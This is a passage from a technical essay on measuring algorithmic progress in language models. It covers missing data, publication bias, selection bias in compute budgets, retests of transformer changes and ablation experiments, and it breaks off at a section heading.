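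Ho and colleagues also kept the full sample and added a separate term for the transformer's advantage. The central coefficients in the NeurIPS text then imply a halving time of about 3.4 months, compared with 6.6 months without the term, even though accounting separately for one of the biggest improvements should make the remaining progress slower. The coefficients are too uncertain to take this result literally, but it is another sign that the data cannot separate the sources of progress well.

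In a further test, they let the rate of progress change at the start of a chosen year between 2016 and 2020. Estimated progress was faster after the cut-off in every case, usually only slightly, but much faster when the cut-off was 2017. The slow early rate is estimated from few models. They conclude that there is no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but note that the test could easily miss a smaller one.

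### Models with missing data

Ho and colleagues filled some gaps in their data. If a paper followed a known design without giving a parameter count, they used the count of the earlier model. If a paper did not give the number of epochs, they calculated it by multiplying context length, batch size and training steps, then dividing by the size of the training text.

Random errors in such entries bias the estimated halving time. They blur the relation between size and loss, which makes the fitted exponents too small, and the halving time depends on the yearly rates divided by those exponents. For example, if errors made the data exponent a tenth too small, a true halving time of 7.4 months would appear as 6.6 months.

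For many commercial models, missing values can't be filled in from other sources. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's parameter count, and a company that offers a model only through an online service may not provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. Outsiders can count a downloadable model's parameters and measure its perplexity, but they can't work out from the model how much text it was trained on.

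The amount of text a model was trained on is often unknown. Mertens and colleagues started from a public leaderboard with more than 4,000 downloadable models, but could find the number of training tokens for only 770 of them. For 16 other models, they relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Without these 16, compute was still the main source of gains at the frontier. However, excluding them removes large proprietary models, so this result applies to a different, weaker frontier.

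AI companies are disclosing less about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found that the average had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40. Training compute and training data were among the least disclosed topics. Part of the fall may come from new indicators and a different set of companies, but companies also stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed a training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025, even though it was still one of the three most transparent companies. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 came late.

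If closed developers use much better methods than everyone else, leaving out their models makes progress at the frontier look too slow. Mertens and colleagues' developer coefficients give little sign of this. They imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI get about 9 to 13 times more from a unit of compute than small developers do, compared with 5 times for Meta, 6 for Google and 61 for Microsoft. But the standard errors for the three closed developers are nearly as large as the coefficients, so the data are compatible with even a tenfold advantage over Meta.

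## Allowing for publication bias

Even if a dataset's builders choose carefully among published models, they can't include results that were never published. Publication bias arises because successful results are more likely than unsuccessful ones to be published or included in the dataset. It makes a given year's methods look better than they were, but it changes the estimated rate of progress only if the exaggeration grows or shrinks over time or depends on how much compute a model used.

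### How successes become over-represented

Failures can drop out at several points between an experiment and a row in a dataset:

- A team tries a new method, the method fails, and nobody writes it up.
- A team trains the same model several times and reports only the best run.
- A team tunes its new method for weeks but copies the baseline's settings from an old paper.
- Many teams tune against the same test set for years, so lucky fits to that text accumulate.
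- The dataset's builders copy the bold figure from each results table, as Ho and colleagues did for papers with ten or more models.

Reporting only the best run probably has the smallest effect, at least for the recurrent networks of the 2010s. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis and colleagues retrained their best networks with new random seeds, which determine a network's starting values. Perplexity varied by about 0.4 on Penn Treebank and 0.5 on WikiText-2, and the run they had originally selected was about one standard deviation better than the average rerun. On Penn Treebank, that difference is roughly 0.007 nats, or less than a month of progress at the Ho et al. rate.

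A lucky random seed can still determine which of two similar designs looks better. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) reports that one seed gave the best result for one variant of a 123-million-parameter model and the worst for another. Comparing the variants on that seed alone therefore exaggerated the gap as much as the tested seeds allowed.

Unpublished failures are harder to study, because outsiders rarely learn of them. The best evidence comes from a neighbouring field that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 82 articles that compared such a method with a standard numerical one. Of these, 76 claimed that machine learning outperformed the standard method, and only four that it did worse. But 60 of the 76 used a weak baseline. When McGreivy and Hakim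 repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline, the standard method did better in seven. They chose mostly highly cited articles, so that proportion may not hold for the whole field.

### When the bias tilts a trend

Suppose that language models' losses are normally distributed around the true trend with a standard deviation of 0.10 nats. The average published loss is then 0.080 nats too low if only the better half of models are published, and 0.176 nats too low if only the best tenth are.

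If a field published only the best half of its results every year, the published results would show the wrong level of performance but exactly the right rate of progress. If the field gradually tightened its selection from the best half to the best tenth over ten years, this would add about 0.01 nats a year of false progress, compared with the 0.105 that Ho and colleagues attribute to algorithms. Removing the false progress would lengthen the NeurIPS halving time from 6.1 months to about 6.7.

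These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows what share of language-modelling experiments were published in any year. The effect is proportional to the scatter. Ho and colleagues' equation is typically off by 0.22 nats when predicting a model's loss, partly because of differences in scoring. With that much scatter, the same tightening would add 0.021 nats a year, and the corrected halving time would be 7.6 months.

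The bias can also change while the publication filter stays the same. If the field always publishes the best half but the scatter shrinks from 0.15 to 0.05 nats over ten years, perhaps because good training recipes spread, the bias shrinks from 0.120 to 0.040 nats. Progress then looks 0.008 nats a year slower than it was.

It isn't clear whether the filter on publication became stricter or looser between 2012 and 2023. Competition for conference places grew, which should have made it stricter, but posting preprints without review also became routine.

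### If only records reach print

Publication bias is harder to allow for when results are published only if they beat the current record, because selection then depends on the score itself. A model trained with little compute has to be unusually good for its size to beat the record, while a large model can be ordinary. The published small models therefore look almost as good as the large ones, and the estimated effect of compute is too small. As the record improves, a model of any given size also has to beat the average for its size by more each year, which can itself add a time trend.

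The table gives an invented example. In it, the large training budget is four times the small one and lowers loss by 0.10 nats. A year of better methods also lowers loss by 0.10 nats, and models scatter by 0.10 nats around their average. The record to beat is 3.45 nats in the first year and 3.25 in the second.

| Average published loss (nats) | Everything published | Only records, both years | Only records in year 1, everything in year 2 |
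|---|---|---|---|
| Small budget, year 1 | 3.50 | 3.39 | 3.39 |
| Large budget, year 1 | 3.40 | 3.35 | 3.35 |
| Small budget, year 2 | 3.40 | 3.21 | 3.40 |
| Large budget, year 2 | 3.30 | 3.19 | 3.30 |
| Apparent gain from 4× compute | 0.100 | 0.029 | 0.068 |
| Apparent gain from one year | 0.100 | 0.171 | 0.017 |
| Apparent halving time | 6 months | 1 month | about 2 years |

If the record rule applies throughout, compute seems to matter less and time more, so the estimated halving time is far too short. If the field drops the rule after the first year, ordinary models enter the data and hide most of the real progress, which makes the estimate far too long. The direction of the net bias therefore depends on how fast the record falls and on whether authors and reviewers become more or less insistent on beating it.

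The Ho et al. sample is much less extreme than this. Many of its papers contributed models of several sizes, and a small model in a paper about a large one doesn't have to beat earlier models for the paper to be published. The compute exponent Ho et al. fitted is also close to the one Kaplan and colleagues measured in their own training runs, which were not selected for publication. This counts against a severe distortion, though not decisively, because Hoffmann and colleagues found a much larger exponent in their own runs.

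### What retuned models score

Researchers get more direct evidence by retraining published methods with equal care. Melis and colleagues did this for the LSTM and two newer recurrent designs that had beaten it, the recurrent highway network and one found by a search program. An automatic tuner chose each design's learning rate, dropout strength and a few other settings. The published LSTMs in the table already used the same kind of dropout as the retuned ones. The last column divides the fall in loss by 0.105 nats.

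| Design | Corpus | Published perplexity (parameters) | Retuned, 24 million parameters | Difference in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Penn Treebank | 69.0 (28 million) | 58.3 | 1.6 |
| Recurrent highway network | Penn Treebank | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 | 0.5 |
| Design found by search | Penn Treebank | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 | 0.7 |
| LSTM | WikiText-2 | 87.7 (22 million) | 65.9 | 2.7 |

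The LSTM has the worst published score of the three designs on Penn Treebank but the best score after retuning. Melis and colleagues think the highway network gained less from retuning because its inventors had already tuned it more extensively. They call this extra tuning nearly unavoidable when people develop a new model.

Tuning explains only part of the difference, because the retuned networks also had some extra design options. A cleaner comparison comes from a one-layer LSTM with 24 million parameters, which scored 76.3 on WikiText-2 with the settings that worked best on Penn Treebank and 65.9 with settings chosen for WikiText-2. This gap equals 1.4 years of progress. According to Melis and colleagues, earlier papers had reused Penn Treebank settings for their WikiText-2 scores.

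Unequal tuning distorts a paper's claims more than it distorts a trend. A weak baseline exaggerates a new method's advantage, but a progress dataset uses each model's own score. Tuning distorts the trend only if the effort put into it changes over time. For example, if a dataset contains a 2016 LSTM with a perplexity of 69.0 and a 2017 LSTM with a perplexity of 58.3, the equation will attribute the 0.17-nat difference to a year of better algorithms, even if it came from better tuning.

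Some of that gain is real, because knowing how to tune a network is part of knowing how to train it. But the tuner took about 1,500 trials to find the settings for one LSTM, and a dataset normally records the compute of a single training run. If every trial ran to full length, counting them all would multiply the compute by 1,500, equivalent to over five years of progress if the compute needed halves every 6.1 months. Earlier teams ran uncounted trials too, so leaving trials out biases the trend only if their number has grown over time.

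### Retests of transformers and optimisers

Researchers later retested changes to the transformer. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, trained a 223-million-parameter baseline and dozens of published modifications in one codebase, with nearly all settings fixed. Of 51 variants, 15 had a lower reported loss than the baseline's 1.838 nats, only eight of them by more than 0.02. Five of those eight were versions of one idea, a gated layer inside the network, and the other three had more parameters than the baseline. To check for coding errors, the team contacted the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all confirmed that the code was correct.

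This supports the view that many published gains depend on the original set-up, but the fixed settings may have favoured the baseline. Narang and colleagues argue that a useful change should work without delicate tuning, and that if poor tuning were the whole problem, more of the modifications would have happened to suit those settings. To test the objection, they also tried 25 new configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer, and only two beat the first attempt. The best lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265 nats, more than a year's worth of progress, but the baseline had reached 2.182 after the same number of training steps.

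Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, with 19 mostly newer modifications and a 1.2-billion-parameter baseline. They scored the models on 12 question-answering and reasoning tests, and used three baseline runs to measure the noise. Six modifications beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations. But if 19 useless methods each have a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck, there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one passes. After they corrected for this, two of the six results remained significant. One of those two modifications then failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of the three seeds.

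All seven promising modifications that finished training at 3 billion parameters still scored above the baseline, including six that had lost significance after the correction or had never looked significant. But Zhao and colleagues ran the baseline only once at that size, so an unusually high or low baseline score would shift all seven comparisons in the same direction.

The effect of weak baselines is clearest in research on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters during training. Papers have often claimed that new optimisers reach a given loss 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW, the standard choice. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately, for models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and several amounts of training data. No alternative was more than about 1.4 times faster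 than AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the advantage was about 1.1 times. Changing only the learning rate in a commonly used AdamW recipe made a small model train up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of those claimed for new optimisers.

At 6.1 months per halving, a twofold speed-up equals about six months of progress and a 1.1-fold speed-up less than one. Adding up the gains that papers claim would therefore badly overestimate progress. Fitting a trend to absolute scores avoids this particular error.

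Retests can also miss real gains, because a method that fails in a small retest may still contribute to progress at larger scale. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes an addition to the transformer called Canon layers. In an earlier test with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the gains were generally smaller than the variation between seeds. In larger runs, with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the worst model with Canon layers beat the best model without them in each of the four transformer settings.

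### Reusing one test set

Researchers tested models on Penn Treebank and WikiText for years, which can produce false progress even if nobody trains on the test text. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that if one picks the model with the lowest error on a test set, that error will understate the model's true error. Keeping the test set hidden doesn't solve this because, as *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) points out, the choice of model depends on the scores, so the usual statistical guarantees no longer apply.

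In practice the damage seems modest. The same paper cites an analysis of over a hundred Kaggle machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. When researchers built new test sets for two image benchmarks, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 per cent on one and 11 to 14 per cent on the other. But the models kept their ranking, and *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the fall to differences between the old and new images. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overtuning (excessive fitting to the validation scores) in about 60 per cent of tuning runs.

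A rough calculation for Penn Treebank supports this. Its test set measures a model's loss with a standard error of about 0.01 nats. If researchers tried a thousand equally good models and kept the best, its loss would look about 0.03 nats too low, equivalent to a total of around four months of progress over the whole period. The true figure is probably smaller, because models tend to have high loss on the same passages, so their errors partly cancel in a comparison. Repeated tuning based on earlier scores could make it larger.

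Melis and colleagues' results include one possible case. The design found by search, which its makers had selected for its performance on Penn Treebank, trailed the LSTM in perplexity by 2 per cent on that corpus and by 6 per cent on WikiText-2. Melis and colleagues suspect overfitting to Penn Treebank but say they would need more data to conclude this. Ho and colleagues exclude models found by architecture search anyway.

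### Remedies and their limits

Nobody appears to have measured publication bias in a dataset of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues list changes in how researchers evaluate models among their limitations, but not failures missing from the dataset. The closest work is by Whitfill, who studies a different kind of selection, in which developers with more data or compute also have better algorithms.

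The easiest remedy is to record every row of a paper's results table, including failed variants and ablations (versions with one component removed). The gap between a paper's best model and its other models would show how much selection happens within papers, and whether it has grown. But authors choose ablations to show that a component matters, so the ablations are not a fair sample of what they tried. The analysis would also have to allow for correlation between variants from the same paper, and it would still miss methods that never reached any table.

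Medical researchers often look for missing studies with a funnel plot, which shows each study's estimated effect against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely and evenly around the average, so a gap on the unfavourable side suggests that some studies with unfavourable results were never published. This method works poorly for perplexities because models scored on the same corpus use the same test text, so their precision hardly varies. The models also differ in size, data and date, so their perplexities don't estimate one common effect.

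*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a systematic review of methods that save computation, checked for publication bias by comparing how often journal and conference papers claimed an improvement with how often preprints did, adjusting for scale and year. It could not use funnel plots because it counted claims of improvement instead of collecting effect sizes. Researchers could make a similar comparison of the losses in a dataset on algorithmic progress. A difference would suggest that reviewers filter results, but the comparison can't detect work that authors abandoned before writing a preprint.

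A selection model goes further and tries to correct the estimate. Let μ be the loss that the scaling equation predicts for a model, σ the scatter around it, and R the record at the time. If only results below R reach print, the probability density of a published loss L is

f(L) = φ((L − μ)/σ) / [σ · Φ((R − μ)/σ)], for L < R

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. An ordinary regression leaves out the Φ term, which is the probability that the result reached print at all. Including it tells the fit that a small model in the data was probably a lucky one.

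Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, used a model of this kind on studies that diagnose brain disorders with machine learning. Published accuracy in that field falls as studies get larger, the opposite of what more data should do, because a small study can reach a high accuracy by luck and the unlucky ones stay unpublished. The method recovered the true curve in simulations. On real data, Saidi and colleagues compared its estimates of the highest achievable accuracy with later, larger studies:

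| Diagnosis from brain images | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Later large study |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.88 (0.84 to 0.96) | 0.91 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.73 (0.70 to 0.81) | 0.80 |
| Autism | 0.87 (0.80 to 0.93) | 0.75 |

Two of the three later results fall inside the interval. The correction would be harder for language models. Saidi and colleagues assume that luck and overfitting shrink in a known way as the sample grows, which helps to separate them from real performance. That assumption doesn't help with perplexities on a shared test text, so the correction would depend heavily on the assumed bell curve and on a publication rule that nobody has observed. Many published models don't beat the record, so a realistic rule would make publication more likely for better scores without making it certain.

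Retraining old models with equal tuning avoids these assumptions, but it takes a lot of compute and still requires judgement about what counts as equal. Wen and colleagues tuned each optimiser in up to 12 combinations of model size and data, yet they disagree with a concurrent study about whether an optimiser called Muon beats one called Mars. They think the main reason is that the two teams used different batch sizes. Retraining also measures a different quantity from the one Ho and colleagues estimated. It isolates progress in network design from progress in tuning, which is useful, but a retuned 2014 network no longer shows what a developer could achieve in 2014.

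Registering experiments in advance could prevent much of the problem in future datasets. Some psychology journals accept registered studies before the results are known. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison in which 44 per cent of these studies reported a positive result, compared with 96 per cent of ordinary papers. Some of that difference may arise because researchers register riskier hypotheses. Registration also suits a single planned experiment better than the hundreds of quick trials behind a language model.

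Automatic logging suits such trials better, and Wen and colleagues released the logs of their runs along with their code. The OpenAI contest that Paudel and Sheshappanavar analysed shows what a public log can add. Only 61 of its 1,810 submissions are verified leaderboard entries, so a dataset of records would have missed nearly all the submissions. With the full log, they could compare each technique's apparent benefit among all entries with its benefit among the 429 strongest. Almost every benefit shrank to about zero or below in the stronger group, because techniques that arrived late appeared mostly in entries that were already good. The largest benefit, from blending in a simple model based on word-sequence counts, stayed positive but fell from 0.180 to 0.080 bits per byte.

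Even this log has no score for 332 of the submissions, and entrants reported most of the other scores themselves. It also omits any run that an entrant chose not to submit. Companies that train frontier models have less reason than contest entrants to publish their failed runs, and a new logging rule cannot recover the experiments that researchers abandoned between 2012 and 2023.

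## Allowing for compute budgets that depend on algorithm quality

Even if the dataset included every trained model, the estimated rate of progress could be biased, because laboratories don't choose the size of a training run at random. They usually test their methods on small runs before deciding how much data and compute to use. Whitfill argued in August 2025 that this could make the Ho et al. estimate either too high or too low.

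### How hidden quality biases both coefficients

The Ho et al. equation makes algorithm quality depend only on the date. Taken literally, this implies that Anthropic, xAI and a university group had equally good methods in 2025. Whitfill therefore adds a term ε, which is how far a laboratory's data efficiency is above or below the trend for its date, in log units. A laboratory with ε = 0.7 gets about as much from one token as an average laboratory gets from two. By definition ε is uncorrelated with date, and the dataset doesn't record it.

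To keep the algebra short, Whitfill assumes unlimited parameters and no irreducible loss, so that only the data term of the scaling law remains. Taking logarithms gives

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε

A researcher who can't observe ε has to fit this equation without the last term. This doesn't bias the estimates if ε is unrelated to D. But if laboratories with better methods also train on more data, the fit attributes the effect of both to D, so β comes out too large. Because training sets grew over the years, the fit then attributes too much of the fall in loss over time to D and too little to the date, so β_year comes out too small. The estimated rate of progress is β_year/β, so both errors make it too low.

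In an invented example, training sets grow tenfold in four years, loss falls by 20 per cent and the true β is 0.05. Within each year, large laboratories train on ten times as much data as small ones.

| Value of a token at large laboratories, compared with small ones | Fitted β | Share of the fall in loss attributed to algorithms | Apparent halving time of the data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same (no bias) | 0.050 | 48% | 15 months |
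| Twice as high | 0.065 | 33% | 30 months |
| Half as high | 0.035 | 64% | 8 months |

Whitfill's theorem generalises this. In a large sample, the estimated rate is too low if the covariance of ln D and ε is positive, and too high if it is negative. The theorem requires three mild conditions, which are that training sets grow over time, more data lowers loss, and algorithms improve. It also requires the covariance to be greater than −V, where V is the variance of ln D after removing its time trend. By the formulas in the proof, this last condition holds exactly when the fitted β is positive, as it is in the Ho et al. fit.

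Those formulas can be written more simply. Let k be the covariance divided by V, and s the yearly growth of ln D. Then

fitted β = β(1 + k)

fitted rate + s = (true rate + s) / (1 + k)

Multiplying the two lines shows that the regression recovers the true value of β × (rate + s), the total yearly fall in ln L. However, it divides that fall incorrectly between data and algorithms.

### Which sign to expect

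Whitfill argues that the link between dataset size and algorithm quality could be positive or negative. Firms that are good at handling data also tend to be good at training, so those with the largest datasets may have the best algorithms. But better algorithms also reduce the need for data, which could make the link negative. For example, if Anthropic could release the leading model with a modest amount of data, and cared only about leading, it would have no reason to use more.

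Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues for a positive link, on the grounds that better methods raise the expected performance of a large run and so make it more worthwhile. Its main evidence is that spending on compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved. But this is a trend over time, and ε concerns only differences between laboratories at the same date. The post's example of DeepSeek-V3 is closer to a negative link, since the model performed at least as well as Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models.

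If publication favours record results, compute budget and algorithm quality can also be negatively correlated among published models, even when no laboratory adjusts its budget, because the small models that get published tend to use unusually good methods. Academic groups that use older designs on small budgets make the correlation more positive.

There is little direct evidence on whether compute budgets depend on algorithm quality. Mertens and colleagues found that developers of larger models tended to get less from each unit of compute, perhaps because repeated experiments are easier at small scale, but the relationship was not statistically significant. We can't answer the question from the Ho et al. data either. Ordinary least squares makes the residuals uncorrelated with ln D by construction, so plotting one against the other would show no trend even if ε and D were strongly related.

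Compute can also influence methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that, because developers were scaling up, they may have found methods that favour large runs, while academic groups improve methods for small runs. A laboratory's algorithm quality would then depend on the size of the run, and a single ε could not describe it.

The problem is smaller for models trained only on a benchmark's own text, because their developers can't adjust D to suit the quality of their methods. They can still choose which benchmark to use and how many parameters to train, and Whitfill's argument applies equally to the number of parameters.

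### The simulation

To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill simulated losses for the real publication dates and data sizes in the Ho et al. dataset. Whitfill set the true β to 0.37 and the true rate of progress to 45 per cent a year, roughly half the rate Ho et al. found for data. Whitfill then varied the correlation between ε and ln D from −1 to 1, ran 1,000 simulations at each value, and fitted the equation without ε.

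The estimated rate was 16.5 per cent a year at a correlation of 0.5 and 93 per cent at −0.5. The data needed to reach a given loss actually halved about every 18 months, but the estimated halving times were 50 months and 9 months respectively.

Whitfill warns that these results depend on the assumed spread of quality, in which the standard deviation of ε was half the average progress since the reference year. Both published results fit the formulas above if training sets in the data grew about 2.6-fold a year (s ≈ 0.95) and k was about ±0.25. If the spread were half as large, the same correlations would give roughly 29 and 66 per cent.

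The assumed spread may be realistic. If the average model came out seven years after the reference year, for example, a laboratory one standard deviation above average would get nearly five times as much from each token as an average one. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in compute efficiency between a major developer's 90th- and 10th-percentile models. That gap corresponds to a standard deviation of about a factor of four, though for a different measure and period.

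### Is progress overstated ninefold?

Whitfill compares Ho and colleagues' estimate of β, about 0.04, with the value of around 0.37 from experiments that avoid this selection bias by varying data while keeping algorithms fixed. If their β is nine times too small, Ho and colleagues overestimate β_year/β by a factor of nine. The arXiv halving time would then rise from 8.4 months to more than six years, and the total gain from 2014 to 2023 would be less than threefold. That seems too small, since Ho and colleagues cite a 2017 transformer that matched a 2014 network at translation with 61 times less compute. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

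The inputs are also less settled than the comparison suggests. Whitfill attributes the 0.37 to both Hoffmann and colleagues and a later replication, but the original paper's fit gave 0.285. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the law to data reconstructed from the paper's plots. It found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding had distorted the published parameters. The reported confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, but Hoffmann's team had probably run fewer than 500. The corrected exponent is 0.366, and the corrected fit agrees with the original advice on balancing parameters and data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports that advice. The other figure in the comparison is 0.04 in the arXiv text but 0.030 in the NeurIPS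 text. The ratio ranges from 7 to 12, depending on which figures one uses.

A more serious problem is that the ninefold figure comes from correcting β but not β_year. Under Whitfill's own formulas, selection biases both coefficients but not the total yearly fall in ln L. The table applies this to the arXiv coefficients, with training sets growing 2.6-fold a year.

| True β, if selection reduced it to 0.040 | Corrected β_year | Halving time of the data needed |
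|---|---|---|
| 0.040 (no selection) | 0.036 | 9 months |
| 0.050 | 0.026 | 16 months |
| 0.060 | 0.017 | 29 months |
| 0.078 | 0 | no progress |
| 0.37 | −0.28 | none: the data needed doubles every 11 months |

If selection explained the whole gap between 0.37 and 0.04, algorithms would have to have become drastically worse every year. This check is rough because it puts coefficients from the full equation into a simplified one, but it makes selection very unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. The simulation supports this conclusion, since with its spread of quality, even a perfect negative correlation would only reduce β from 0.37 to about 0.18.

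The middle rows are more worrying for the Ho et al. estimate than the ninefold claim. If selection had reduced β only from 0.05 to 0.04, the true rate of progress would be about 40 per cent lower than the estimate.

### Other reasons for the low exponent

Ho and colleagues' own explanation is that most of their models were trained with between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, a range in which the competing scaling laws have similar slopes.

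A related reason is that the exponents describe different quantities. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents apply to the loss above an irreducible floor, whereas Ho and colleagues set the floor to zero, so theirs apply to the whole loss. Because the floor never shrinks, the whole loss falls more slowly in percentage terms than the part above the floor. With unlimited parameters, as in Whitfill's simplification, the corrected law is L = 1.817 + 2,085/D^0.366. The best-fitting exponent for the whole loss is then 0.21 near 100 million tokens, 0.07 near 10 billion and 0.04 near 100 billion. The missing floor could therefore explain nearly all of the gap for the largest training sets, but much less for a model trained only on WikiText-103.

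Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, show that choices like this can produce a low exponent without any selection. Kaplan and colleagues reported that loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.057, while the Chinchilla law implies 0.178 for loss above the floor. Pearce and Song generated artificial results from the Chinchilla law and analysed them as Kaplan's team had, using small models, no floor, and a parameter count that left out the embedding layers, which represent the vocabulary. They roughly recovered Kaplan's exponent. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports an even lower exponent, about 0.03, for its larger training runs.

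Ho and colleagues think leaving out the floor matters little, because their exponents hardly changed when they included one. This is a weak check, since they also say their data can't determine the floor.

The halving time depends more on the slope of the loss curve, meaning the loss saved by each doubling of compute, than on the exponent. A yearly gain of 0.105 nats and a halving time of 6.1 months imply a saving of about 0.053 nats per doubling. With the best split between parameters and data, the corrected Chinchilla law gives a saving per doubling of 0.23 nats at the bottom of the Ho et al. compute range, 0.09 in the middle and 0.04 at the top. If the yearly gain is right, the 6.1-month estimate overstates progress about fourfold at the bottom and less than twofold in the middle, and understates it at the top. This comparison is rough because the law describes transformers scored on a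 different text, but it suggests a correction much smaller than ninefold for most of the range.

### Replies and remedies

Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's lead author, accepted the criticism in Epoch AI's newsletter, calling it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho still thinks that compute requirements fall several-fold a year, partly because different methods give similar answers. That agreement is only moderately reassuring, because most of these methods use observational data and could have the same bias. Ho's best guess, which includes improvements made after the main training run, is 10× a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 50×. The reply does not include a new estimate of the 2024 result that corrects for selection.

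A later paper by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), comes closer to a correction. It measures the effect of compute within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, on the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when an AI agent completes it in half of its attempts. They divided the growth of the time horizon by the within-family effect of compute, then subtracted the growth of compute. This left algorithmic progress of about 3.5× a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.9× to 37×.

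The central estimate is close to that of Ho and colleagues, which is evidence against a ninefold error. But it measures a different outcome over a different period, and it relies on a slope estimated from only two model families. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, a slope 10 per cent lower would raise the estimate to about 4.7× a year, and one 10 per cent higher would reduce it to 2.8×. Another problem is that all sizes of Llama 3.1 were trained on the same text, so the larger models had less data per parameter. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by calculating how much compute a well-balanced run would have needed to reach the same loss.

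Comparing models from the same developer is a weaker version of this approach. The regression by Mertens and colleagues has a separate constant for each major developer, which removes the effect of any lasting advantage, such as better engineers. It can't remove the large differences between models from the same developer. Ho and colleagues could similarly give each paper its own constant and estimate the effect of scale only by comparing models within the same paper. Their alternative fit, which allows for correlated errors within papers, only partly addresses the problem because it still uses differences between papers to estimate the exponents.

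One of the two more complete remedies Whitfill proposes is to run experiments in which researchers assign compute or algorithms to training runs, for example by training old and new methods at the same set of budgets. A laboratory's judgement of its own methods then can't affect the comparison.

The other is to find what economists call an instrument, something that changes how much laboratories train without changing their methods. Suppose a funder awarded extra compute by lottery. Winners and other entrants would have equally good methods on average, so a difference in their models' losses would show the effect of scale alone. If the winners trained on four times as much data and had losses 5 per cent lower, β would be about 0.037. Real instruments are hard to find because laboratories also use compute to develop their methods. Lottery winners would probably use some of the extra compute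 for experiments, and a chip shortage that shrank training runs would also slow research.

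## Checking the estimate against controlled training runs

Retraining old and new methods side by side is the most direct way to follow Whitfill's advice and assign methods to training runs. One team chooses the text, tokenizer, scoring procedure and compute budget for every model, so none of these can vary with a method's age. The team also keeps failed runs in the results. Tuning is harder to equalise, but the team can at least give each method the same number of trials. Someone still has to choose which methods to retrain, and hardly anyone can afford to train an outdated design at the scale of a modern commercial model.

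Hernandez and Brown set the precedent in 2020 with image classifiers. They re-implemented open-source models and found that matching AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months.

### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues did something similar for language models in a November 2025 paper, which they revised a year later. They asked whether the innovations of 2012 to 2023 add up to the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated. They trained all their models on a sample of C4, a public collection of web pages, with GPT-2's tokenizer, and measured the loss on 500,000 tokens of validation text. They expressed a method's benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the older method needs to reach the same loss.

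The first experiments started with a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and swapped one component at a time for an alternative. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so each run took about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP. The gains are measured at a loss of 5.3 nats, the lowest that every version reached.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
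| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of token positions | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU (a gated layer) instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| A simpler form of normalisation (RMSNorm) | 1.09× |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05× |

Together, these changes save less compute than multiplying their separate gains would suggest. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" transformer that combined the older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Based on the separate results, it should have needed 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. For the full change from an LSTM to the modern transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×. They attribute the difference to old components doing more harm in a design built around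 their replacements than in their original designs. Multiplying gains from separate papers would therefore overstate progress even if every paper were right.

The measured figures are also somewhat uncertain. They come from curves fitted through many runs, and reading them off individual training curves gives 2.7× instead of 1.33× for the retro transformer and 5.9× instead of 7.9× for the LSTM. The models are also very weak, since a loss of 5.3 nats is a perplexity of 200.

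### A gain that grows with compute

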